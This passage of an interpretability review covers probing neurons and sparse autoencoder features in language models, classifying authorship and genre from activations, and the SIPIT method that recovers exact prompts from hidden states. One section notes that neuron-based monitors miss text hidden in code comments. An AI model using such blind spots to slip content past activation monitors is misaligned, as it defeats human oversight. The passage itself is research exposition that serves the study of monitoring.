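and to train the probe on the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. Averaged over models and text properties, this gave an F1 of 0.832 with one neuron and 0.890 with eight. An algorithm that searches for the best combination reached 0.831 and 0.902, but took about 180 times as long. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573 and 0.755. A middling score from one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is dedicated to the property.

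The experiments covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on a public text collection called The Pile. Three sets of labels describe the type of text: nine programming languages, nine natural languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and nine of The Pile's sources, including GitHub (source code), FreeLaw (court opinions) and the US Patent and Trademark Office. Each passage was up to 512 tokens long, and the probes used each neuron's average activation over the passage.

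Even the code labels needed cleaning. Gurnee and colleagues kept only files whose language a recognition program identified with over 90% confidence, and skipped the first 50 tokens, which are often a licence notice in English. These steps did little for HTML and XML files, which can contain plain text throughout, and the probes performed worst on those two.

### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the best neurons' activations at every token, because averages don't show which tokens a signal comes from. Some of these neurons, which they called context neurons, were active on most tokens of one kind of text and on few tokens elsewhere.

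The Go neuron, number 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, is active on the keyword `return` only when the surrounding code is Go. Many programming languages use this keyword, so the attention modules must bring in information from earlier tokens, presumably ones such as `func` and `:=`. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies how transformers represent style and domain, which emerge from many tokens together.

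Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons help the model distinguish different uses of the same token. "Die", for instance, is an article in German and a verb in English, so different words are likely to follow it in each language. This would explain why a model trained only to predict the next token develops neurons that mark the language or kind of text at nearly every position.

Another context neuron is active on documents from the US patent office. This neuron is harder to interpret, because patents have their own subject matter, legal phrasing and layout, and any of these could activate it. The label for court opinions has the same problem, because a neuron that separates FreeLaw from Wikipedia, GitHub and six other sources might respond to legal reasoning, or only to the way American courts cite cases. None of the nine sources is a collection of contracts or statutes, so the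 test can't show whether the neuron would respond to legal text in general.

The paper's appendix uses only charts to compare the best single neurons for each source across model sizes, and gives no exact F1 for court opinions or source code.

### What ablation adds to a probe score

A probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues ablated context neurons by setting $a_j$ to zero at every token, which removes the term $a_j v_j$ from the sum, and measured the change in the model's next-token prediction loss. The loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and hardly changed on other text. This is the main evidence that the neurons do something specific to French or Go, since ablating a generally useful neuron would raise the loss on all text.

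The effect was much larger in the smaller model. Ablating the French neuron in the 70M model raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average, while ablating one neuron in the 6.9B model raised it by only 0.2%. If the loss started at 2.5, an 8% increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 18%, and a 0.2% increase would lower it by about 0.5%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one about 12,000, so the larger one may well spread the same function across more neurons.

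A small effect from ablating a neuron is hard to interpret. The team also found neurons from which a probe could read a person's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time barely affected the model's own ability to classify people. Either the model had already computed this information in an earlier layer, or other neurons could make up for the loss.

An observer who only wants to identify the text may not need to know whether the model uses a given neuron. A neuron that is active on all Go code and nothing else is a good detector of Go code either way.

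### Comments, titles and other mismatches

Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers include in their code. A monitor that used one of these neurons to detect code would miss comments and any text hidden in them. The French neuron instead gives false positives, because it is active on French names in English sentences.

A neuron can score well on a test set and still respond mostly to something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. In a larger body of text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test set had contained too few headings to reveal the error.

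Suppose a neuron is active on every title token and on 0.15% of other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 others, it produces about five false positives, so its precision is over 99%. In ordinary text with ten title tokens per 10,000, it produces 15 false positives for every ten correct detections, so its precision drops to 40%. Error messages are also rare in most text, so a detector for them would need testing on text with realistic proportions of them as well as on a balanced set.

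Model size can change which categories have their own neuron. In larger Pythia models, fewer neurons were enough to identify programming languages. For other properties, Gurnee and colleagues expect the reverse, because a larger model can split a broad category into several narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. "Legal text" could similarly split into statutes, contracts and court opinions, leaving no single neuron that covers it all.

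### Features without labels

Sparse probing finds only properties that researchers have thought to label. It also works best when each property corresponds to one neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In an image model, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding and turned to sparse autoencoders.

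Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of medium size. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few items in a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, has a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

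The weights $e_i$ determine when a feature is active, and $b_i$ and $b$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

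The autoencoder is trained without labels, so someone has to name its features afterwards from the texts that activate them. Some of the features for code, displayed together, look like the syntax highlighting in an editor. Another code feature is active on the names of functions that perform addition, including a function that adds only by calling another function.

### A feature for errors in code

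In the dictionary of one million features, Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to bugs in code. They first noticed it on a short Python function with `right` mistyped as `rihgt`. The feature became active at the misspelt variable and stayed active almost continuously. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it doesn't detect typos in general.

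The feature also responds to code errors other than typos. It was active on a division by zero and on a function call to repeat a word minus one times. It also activated on programs that added a string to a number, wrote past the end of an array, asserted that 1 equals 2, or exited with an error code. The researchers don't claim that it covers every kind of error, and suspect that many other features represent particular kinds.

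They then forced the feature to fixed values while the model continued a Python session:

| Code in the prompt | Feature forced to | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addition function, then `add(1, 2)` | 3 times its maximum | An error message |
| Same function with the `rihgt` bug | −5 times its maximum | 3, as if there were no bug |
| Same buggy function, with a prompt for new code at the end | −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the bug |

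In the first case, the invented message was a `TypeError` for adding two integers, which Python allows. The model evidently produced a plausible error report with no error to base it on. Templeton and colleagues report that the third result depended on the exact wording of the prompt, so the first two are stronger evidence.

Ablating a neuron tests whether the model depends on it for ordinary text, while forcing a feature tests what that feature can make the model do. Forcing sometimes uses strengths that never occur naturally, such as three times the feature's maximum.

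### A bug is not an error message

These experiments use code that contains an error, not text that reports one. In the examples with `rihgt`, division by zero and the repeated word, the text ends before Python prints any message, so the feature is responding to the faulty code itself.

Bugs and error messages can occur separately. A program may contain a bug that nobody has run into yet, and a help page may quote `NameError: name 'price' is not defined` to explain it, without including any faulty code. A detector of error messages should be active on the help page and inactive on the buggy program, and a detector of bugs should do the opposite. Log files would be a harder test of the error-message detector because failures and routine events share the same layout.

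The forcing experiments connect the feature to error messages, but they don't settle whether it represents a failure in the code or an upcoming error message. To predict that Python is about to report a failure, a model needs some internal signal that the code will fail, and raising that signal would produce a message. Raising a feature that meant "an error message comes next" would have much the same effect. The second interpretation fits less well with the feature being active from the misspelt variable onwards, several tokens before a message could appear.

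Comparing correct and buggy code, each with and without an error message, would help separate the explanations. No study appears to have done this, or to have measured how accurately any single neuron or feature distinguishes error messages from other code. Even for bugs, Templeton and colleagues show examples and the effects of forcing the feature, but don't report what share of bugs it detects.

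*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured the specificity of four simpler features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Strong activations matched the features' names well, and weak ones matched less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that such names give a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active. The same could be true of a feature named "code error". An observer could raise the threshold to exclude weak activations, but would then miss more errors.

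A model can have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A common Python error is therefore much more likely to have a feature than an error message from obscure laboratory equipment.

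### Features for legal text

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one labeled "legal terminology and references in court case documents". It comes from a dictionary of 32,768 features for the MLP output in layer 2 of Pythia-70M. Another feature, from layer 0 of the same model, is labeled "references to specific legal codes or statutes". GPT-4o-mini wrote both labels.

A feature's layer limits what it can detect. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives no information from earlier tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The statute feature in layer 0 can therefore respond only to individual tokens, such as a section sign, which makes it in effect a weighted word list. The court feature in layer 2 could use context, as the Go neuron does, but its label alone doesn't show that it does.

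Neither entry includes how many legal documents the feature finds or how often it is active on other text. The closest published test is still the one on FreeLaw, which measures whether a neuron can distinguish court opinions from text from eight other sources. To measure recognition of legal text as a whole, researchers would need statutes, contracts and opinions from several countries, as well as similar non-legal text such as news reports about trials, which share much of the vocabulary.

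### Do single neurons have one main job?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, and Templeton and colleagues found support for that view. Of the features they sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

Several studies in 2026 were more favourable to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

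Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. The numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might call them unrelated, because the list doesn't show how one use grew out of another during training.

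*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single use or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy contrast, and a description such as "court opinions" might be enough to distinguish a judgment from a recipe but not from a contract.

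*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested sparsity in 23 open models by keeping only enough neurons per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a reader of the larger model's activations would have to combine more of them at every token.

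Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another without ever adding both together.

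A neuron with one clear job may still be a poor guide to the type of text. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. We can't tell from its activation whether the text is about computer security or the Bible. A context neuron is useful because it tracks the type of text even as the individual words change. We therefore can't infer how many neurons mark a domain from the share that have one job.

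*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the most direct test of neurons as ready-made detectors, in this case of harmful text. The researchers chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the words they promote, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same holds for legal text and error messages, a single neuron would be most useful when there are no labelled examples for training a probe.

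## How well can literary genre and authorship be read?

In *Oliver Twist*, Mrs. Sowerberry takes up "a dim and dirty lamp" and leads the way upstairs. A classifier could attribute this sentence to Charles Dickens because of its phrasing, because it has learned from other pages of the same novel, or because the name Sowerberry hardly occurs anywhere else. The answer would be right in each case, but only the phrasing reflects Dickens's style. Novels make it possible to separate these cues because authors write more than one book and share their genres with other authors.

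### Recognising a novel from one activation

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, tried to recognise novels from a single vector. They cut books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into excerpts of equal length without regard to sentence boundaries, so an excerpt can end in the middle of a word. They ran the excerpts through Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers, and kept only the last token's activation at each layer.

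In the simplest test, a linear classifier had to tell excerpts of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from excerpts of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy rose with the length of the excerpt, from 8 to 128 tokens, and with the depth of the layer. It exceeded 90% for long excerpts in deep layers but was poor for very short excerpts and in early layers. The paper shows the full results only as a colour map, without a figure for each length. Three other models of one to two billion parameters showed the same pattern.

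Eight tokens are about six words, which may contain nothing typical of either author, and a longer excerpt provides more evidence. The effect of depth is partly due to using the last token. In an early layer, its vector mostly represents that one token, because attention has had few chances to bring in information from the others. Depth seems to matter less with vectors averaged across tokens. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, trained probes on such averages to predict word length, punctuation density and other features of style, and found that these features were about equally readable at every layer.

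Sarfati and colleagues then trained a small neural network to pick the right novel out of 13, by seven authors, from excerpts of 128 tokens. It was right 75% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Its mistakes often went to another book by the same author:

| Author | Confusion with the author's other novels | Confusion with other authors' novels |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |
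| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors encode an author's style, but shared subject matter would explain the table about as well. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry, and the network often mixed them up. It rarely confused Melville's *Moby Dick*, which is about a whaling voyage, with his *Pierre*, a family drama set on land.

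The study also included part of every novel in training, so leakage through characters' names is possible, as in the genre experiment on Mistral-7B. One of the published 16-token examples contains "named Silas Marner". The two-novel test has only one book per author, so its result can't distinguish Eliot's style from the contents of *Silas Marner*.

To rule out topic as the explanation, the team had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a 19th-century style on the same six topics. A linear classifier could still tell the two models' texts apart, though the character names each model tends to use might explain this.

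A test on translations suggests that classifiers tell novels apart by their content. A classifier trained to separate Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French was right 79% of the time on the originals and 82% on English translations. Translators replace an author's words and much of the sentence rhythm, but they keep the characters and events. On pairs of novels that included one by Zola, the classifier was right only 63% to 65% of the time.

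### Withholding whole novels

Different tests remove different cues:

| Cue | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The particular book | Test on novels that are absent from training |
| Telltale names | Replace proper nouns with a blank marker |
| Topic | Choose right and wrong answers with the same topic |
| Genre, as a clue to the author | Compare authors who write in the same genre |
| Author, as a clue to the genre | Test on authors who are absent from training |

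In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) used several of these tests. They built one collection for authorship and one for genre, and split both into single sentences of 20 to 50 words.

| | Authorship | Genre |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 81, published 1839–1937 | 30, published 1726–2003 |
| Labels | 27 authors with three novels each | Five genres with six novels each |
| Novels kept out of training | One per author | One per genre |
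| Accuracy of the two best models | Over 50% | Over 70% |
| Same models, withheld novels only | About 6.5 times chance | About 2.5 times chance |

The genres are fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. Every novel in the genre collection has a different author, so the models can't infer a withheld novel's genre from an author in their training data.

Hicke and Mimno got these scores by fine-tuning their models, not by probing them. They continued the training until the models themselves wrote the author's name or the genre. The scores therefore show how well a model adapted to the task can identify author or genre from a sentence, and a probe on an unchanged model might do worse. The two best models were Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL. Two classifiers based on word counts also beat chance on both tasks, but did less well.

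On withheld novels, accuracy was roughly 24% for author and 50% for genre, compared with 3.7% and 20% by chance (27 authors and five genres). All the methods did better on new sentences from novels in their training data, so part of what they learned was specific to those books. A test without withheld novels would therefore have overstated how well the methods recognize author and genre.

### Memorised books and learned style

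A novel withheld from fine-tuning may still have been in a model's original training data, which often includes classic novels. Hicke and Mimno therefore asked both models, before fine-tuning, who had written each test sentence. Llama-3 named the right author for 33.11% of the sentences in the authorship collection, while Flan-T5 did so for one sentence out of 8,181. Hicke and Mimno concluded that Llama-3 draws partly on memorised books, while Flan-T5 learns the authors' styles during fine-tuning.

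Llama-3's results for individual authors support this, but they also show that fine-tuning can erase some of the model's earlier knowledge. Its accuracy on Dickens sentences fell from 88.45% to 44.22% after fine-tuning, while its accuracy on Marie Corelli, a much less famous novelist, rose from 1.3% to 62.05%. Overall, the fine-tuned model attributed 5,021 sentences correctly, including 2,177 that the original model had already attributed correctly. It also correctly attributed about 52% of the sentences that the original model could not, so recall of known passages can't explain most of its success.

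The test for memorisation assumes that a model without fine-tuning can name an author only if it has memorised the text, which is no longer a safe assumption for the strongest models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, 2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from other things they had written.

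The same study weakens another piece of evidence for memorisation. Hicke and Mimno found that Llama-3 recognised more sentences by authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65), as one would expect if it had memorised the most popular books. But Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for stories that were too new to be memorised. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of those by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. A model may know a famous author's style better because it has seen more of it. Memorisation is still a plausible explanation for a model as small as Llama-3 8B, but naming the author correctly isn't enough to prove it.

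Flan-T5's near-total failure is also hard to interpret, because a model's answers can understate what its activations contain. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers on whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The probes separated human and AI texts well, even when related texts were kept together in splitting the data, while the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong direction. Flan-T5's activations might similarly contain information about an author that doesn't show up in its answers.

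Training a model from scratch rules out any help from earlier training. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. An author's recurring characters might have contributed to this result.

These newer methods also tend to be more accurate on longer texts. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 recent stories of under 500 words, and of 13 of 30 with more than 4,000 words. The groups are small, and the longer stories may have had better-known authors, but accuracy also rose with length in the other kinds of text Desai and colleagues tested.

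### Which features of a sentence matter

To find out what the fine-tuned models were responding to, Hicke and Mimno then altered sentences from withheld novels and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing capital letters or punctuation slightly hurt the recognition of authors but not of genres. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by an average of 9.28% for Llama-3 and 4.02% for Flan-T5. The drop is small because a new novel mostly has new characters, whose names the models have never linked to an author. Measuring how much a classifier like the one for *Silas Marner* depends on names would require masking them in a novel it was trained on.

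Shuffling the words and masking common words such as "the" and "her" were among the changes that lowered accuracy most. Masking the same number of random words lowered accuracy even more than masking common ones, so the common words were not especially important. On shuffled sentences, Flan-T5 did worse than a word-count classifier, so it evidently relied on word order.

Sarfati and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their linear classifier still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy when the tokens of both were in random order. But they appear to have trained it on shuffled excerpts, whereas Hicke and Mimno trained on normal sentences and shuffled only the test material. The 97% accuracy shows that the words alone are enough to separate two particular novels, while the drop for Flan-T5 shows that a model trained on normal sentences has come to depend on word order.

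The other two analyses were of the internals of Flan-T5, which has one part that processes the sentence and another that writes the answer. Cross-attention weights between the two parts determine how much each input token contributes while the model writes an author's name or a genre. Punctuation made up 16% of the most distinctive tokens for authors and 12% for genres, and pronouns were the most frequent type of common word in both. The distinctive tokens for Dickens included "Oliver", and those for mystery included "Holmes" and "murder". Hicke and Mimno caution that some of the names may appear because of sentences from novels used in training. A large attention weight is only a rough sign that a token affected the answer.

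For the last analysis, Hicke and Mimno computed an average vector for each word as each author used it, from the final encoder layers of Flan-T5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model recognised authors better if their vectors differed more from the average of all authors (a correlation of 0.57 in size), and if their test sentences were closer to their training sentences (0.66). The measure also counts words that an author never uses, so it mixes vocabulary with usage. For genres, neither correlation was significant. Hicke and Mimno suggest that word usage may distinguish genres less than it distinguishes authors, but with only five genres, such a test could detect only an extremely strong relationship.

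### Author without topic

None of these experiments on novels fully separates authorship from subject and genre. A withheld novel by Arthur Conan Doyle is likely to be an adventure or a mystery, which rules out many of the other 26 authors. Kulumba and colleagues controlled for this using academic papers. They fine-tuned text encoders to judge whether two passages had the same authors, and drew the wrong answers from the same discipline as the original passage.

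The test is hardest for a model that relies on topic when the matching passage comes from a different discipline and the wrong one comes from the same discipline. In this version, an encoder that compares passages token by token chose correctly in 46 of 48 cases, and one that first averages each passage into a single vector did so in 42. Models can therefore recognise authorship even when topic favours the wrong passage, at least in academic prose and when trained for the task.

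Averaging hurt performance much more in a search through a large collection. Matching passages made up 12.1% of the top 20 results with averaged vectors and 48.5% with token-by-token comparison. Stylistic features were about equally readable in both encoders, so Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to how the encoders use those features. A low score from an averaged vector may therefore reflect the averaging more than the activations.

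### Is genre easier to identify than author?

Hicke and Mimno's accuracy was higher for genre, but the models had only five genres to choose from, compared with 27 authors. Relative to chance, they did better on authors. This comparison isn't fair either, since the highest possible score is 27 times chance for authors and only five times for genres. On withheld novels, the share of errors removed, with guessing as the baseline, is roughly

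$$1-\frac{0.76}{0.963}\approx 0.21 \text{ for author}, \qquad 1-\frac{0.50}{0.80}\approx 0.38 \text{ for genre}.$$

By this measure, genre is easier again. Hicke and Mimno conclude that an author's style is easier to characterise than a genre's, though it may be harder to detect. A fairer test would use five authors and five genres, with sentences of the same length from the same period.

Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5 chose the right genre for 44.39% of sentences but almost never named the right author. This comparison is also uneven, because the prompt listed the five genres but no authors.

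Genre is difficult to read partly because its label applies to the whole book. A sentence from *Dracula* about catching a train contains no horror, but it may still have Bram Stoker's punctuation and choice of pronouns. A broad label such as genre can therefore be harder to read from a short passage than a narrow one such as authorship, if fewer sentences show signs of it.

Each novel in these collections has a single author, so anyone who can name the novel can also name its author. The author therefore can't be harder to identify than the book. Genre doesn't follow from authorship in this way, because one author can write in several genres, so genre could be harder to identify than the author.

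## Can the exact input be recovered from the activations at every token?

An observer who has the model's weights and its activations at every token can often recover the exact passage, whereas even a perfect probe returns only a label, such as "narrative" or "Dickens". In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts lead to different activations, and used this result to build a recovery algorithm. Other studies have tested how well recovery works with noise, longer prompts and larger models.

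### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Some parts of a transformer are not injective on their own. For example, the rescaling operation in each layer maps many vectors to the same result. Researchers therefore often assumed that a transformer loses information about its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the model as a whole is injective anyway. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt $s$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. Then, with probability one,

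$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability refers to the random weights with which training begins, not to the choice of prompts. For almost every starting point, no two prompts share a vector, however similar they are.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The model processes text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
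- All its components are real-analytic, which means that they are smooth and equal a power series around every point. The common activation functions GELU and tanh qualify. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, so no particular value has a positive probability.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

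Actual training departs from these assumptions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to every layer and to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. But he notes that clipping gradients or using low-precision arithmetic, both common in practice, can break the guarantee. One can also build an exception by hand by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector, so that swapping one for the other does not change the activations.

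### The proof in three steps

The first step uses smoothness. Take any two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors,

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

Because every component of the model is analytic, $h$ is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The two prompts therefore collide either for all possible weights or only for a negligible set of them.

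The second step shows that two prompts can't collide at every setting of the weights, by finding one setting that separates them. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off the layers so that the last vector depends only on the last token and its position. If they differ only earlier, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies information about the token there. The weights that cause a collision therefore have zero volume, so a random draw has probability zero of landing on them. This also holds for all pairs of prompts together, because there are finitely many pairs.

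The third step shows that training doesn't create collisions. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and loss $L$ replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. To produce a collision with positive probability, this step would have to squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around each point, and is zero where it flattens it. The determinant is analytic as well, so one point where it isn't zero is enough. When all weights are zero, it equals

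$$\left(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\right)^d > 0,$$

where $d$ is the length of the model's vectors and $w$, which is shorter than 1, is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target. Each step can therefore flatten only a negligible set of weights, and the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem guarantees that vectors differ, but two vectors could still be so close that a computer would store them as the same numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and code, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to another prompt's and added every possible next token to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B. Again they found no collisions.

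Another test used prompts that should all lead to the same next word. Each prompt was one of 10,000 different Wikipedia passages followed by "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word should be "dog". The last-token vectors still differed clearly, so they contain more than the model's prediction.

### How SIPIT recovers a prompt

The algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vectors at every position of one layer. It recovers the prompt from left to right by guessing each token and checking the guess.

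In the error message from the beginning, suppose the observer has already recovered everything up to `NameError: name '`. To find the next token, they add a candidate such as `total`, run the model up to the chosen layer, and compare the vector at the new position with the saved one. The vectors don't match, so the observer tries other candidates until `price` reproduces the saved vector, then adds `price` to the recovered text and moves on to the next token. Later tokens don't affect this vector, and by the theorem only one candidate can match.

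This makes the search manageable. With $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$, SIPIT needs at most $T \times |V|$ tests. For 20 tokens and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Mistral-7B, the maximum is

$$20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000,$$

whereas the number of possible 20-token prompts is $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$.

In practice SIPIT needs far fewer tests because it uses the saved activation to choose which token to test next. It puts an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's starting vector, then repeatedly adjusts it to bring the model's output closer to the saved activation. After each adjustment, it tests the nearest untried token. On Mistral-7B, it tested about 60 candidates per position, or 0.19% of the vocabulary.

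| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Tokens recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 150 | 100 | 100% | 107–146 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 seconds |

Ten of the 20-token prompts and a third of the 100-token prompts were sequences of random tokens. SIPIT recovered these too, so it doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. It recovered the long random sequences faster than ordinary sentences. Trying candidates in random order also recovered all the 20-token prompts, but took about 140 times as long. An older method that optimises a whole prompt at once recovered nothing.

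The number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but each test takes longer in a larger model. Recovering the input from Llama-3.1-8B took about 55 seconds per token. At that rate, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor, which is slow but feasible.

### When the search fails

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski studied a similar search that sometimes fails, for reasons that can be identified. They also recover one token at a time, from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. But they adjust the stand-in vector for up to a set number of steps before testing any real token. They then test the nearest tokens, up to a maximum called the candidate window. If none reproduces the saved activation, they accept the nearest one anyway.

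With up to 1,000 steps and a window of 2,000 tokens, the search recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to roughly 84%. With twice the steps and a window of 10,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Most failures therefore came from ending the search too early, not from missing information. SIPIT confirmed this by recovering all of 100 prompts of the same kind, at 0.65 seconds per token. The most thorough version of the other search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

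Recovery failed most often on common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the starting vectors of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits lie further from other tokens, so a patient's name or a password may be easier to recover than the words around it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it consists of counts, not failure rates. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, but so do most tokens in English text, and "the" has more chances to fail than any other word. All 542 also came from about 150 prompts, because one wrong token changes the prefix for every later test. A better test would use failure rates and count only the first wrong token in each prompt.

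The observer can tell whether recovery has worked without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and measure the difference between the resulting activation and the saved one. In prompts recovered exactly, the total difference stayed around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token made the total jump, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in an exact recovery.

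### Noise and rounding

So far the observer had exact activations. Noise matters once it is large enough to make one candidate look like another. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position, after the same prefix. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the right token if the error $e$ in the saved vector satisfies

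$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

If the two closest candidates are 0.6 apart and the error moves the saved vector by less than 0.3, the vector is still closer to the correct candidate than to any other. Von Strauss showed that this limit, half the distance between the closest candidates, can't be improved in general, because a slightly larger error could move two vectors to the point halfway between them, where they would be identical.

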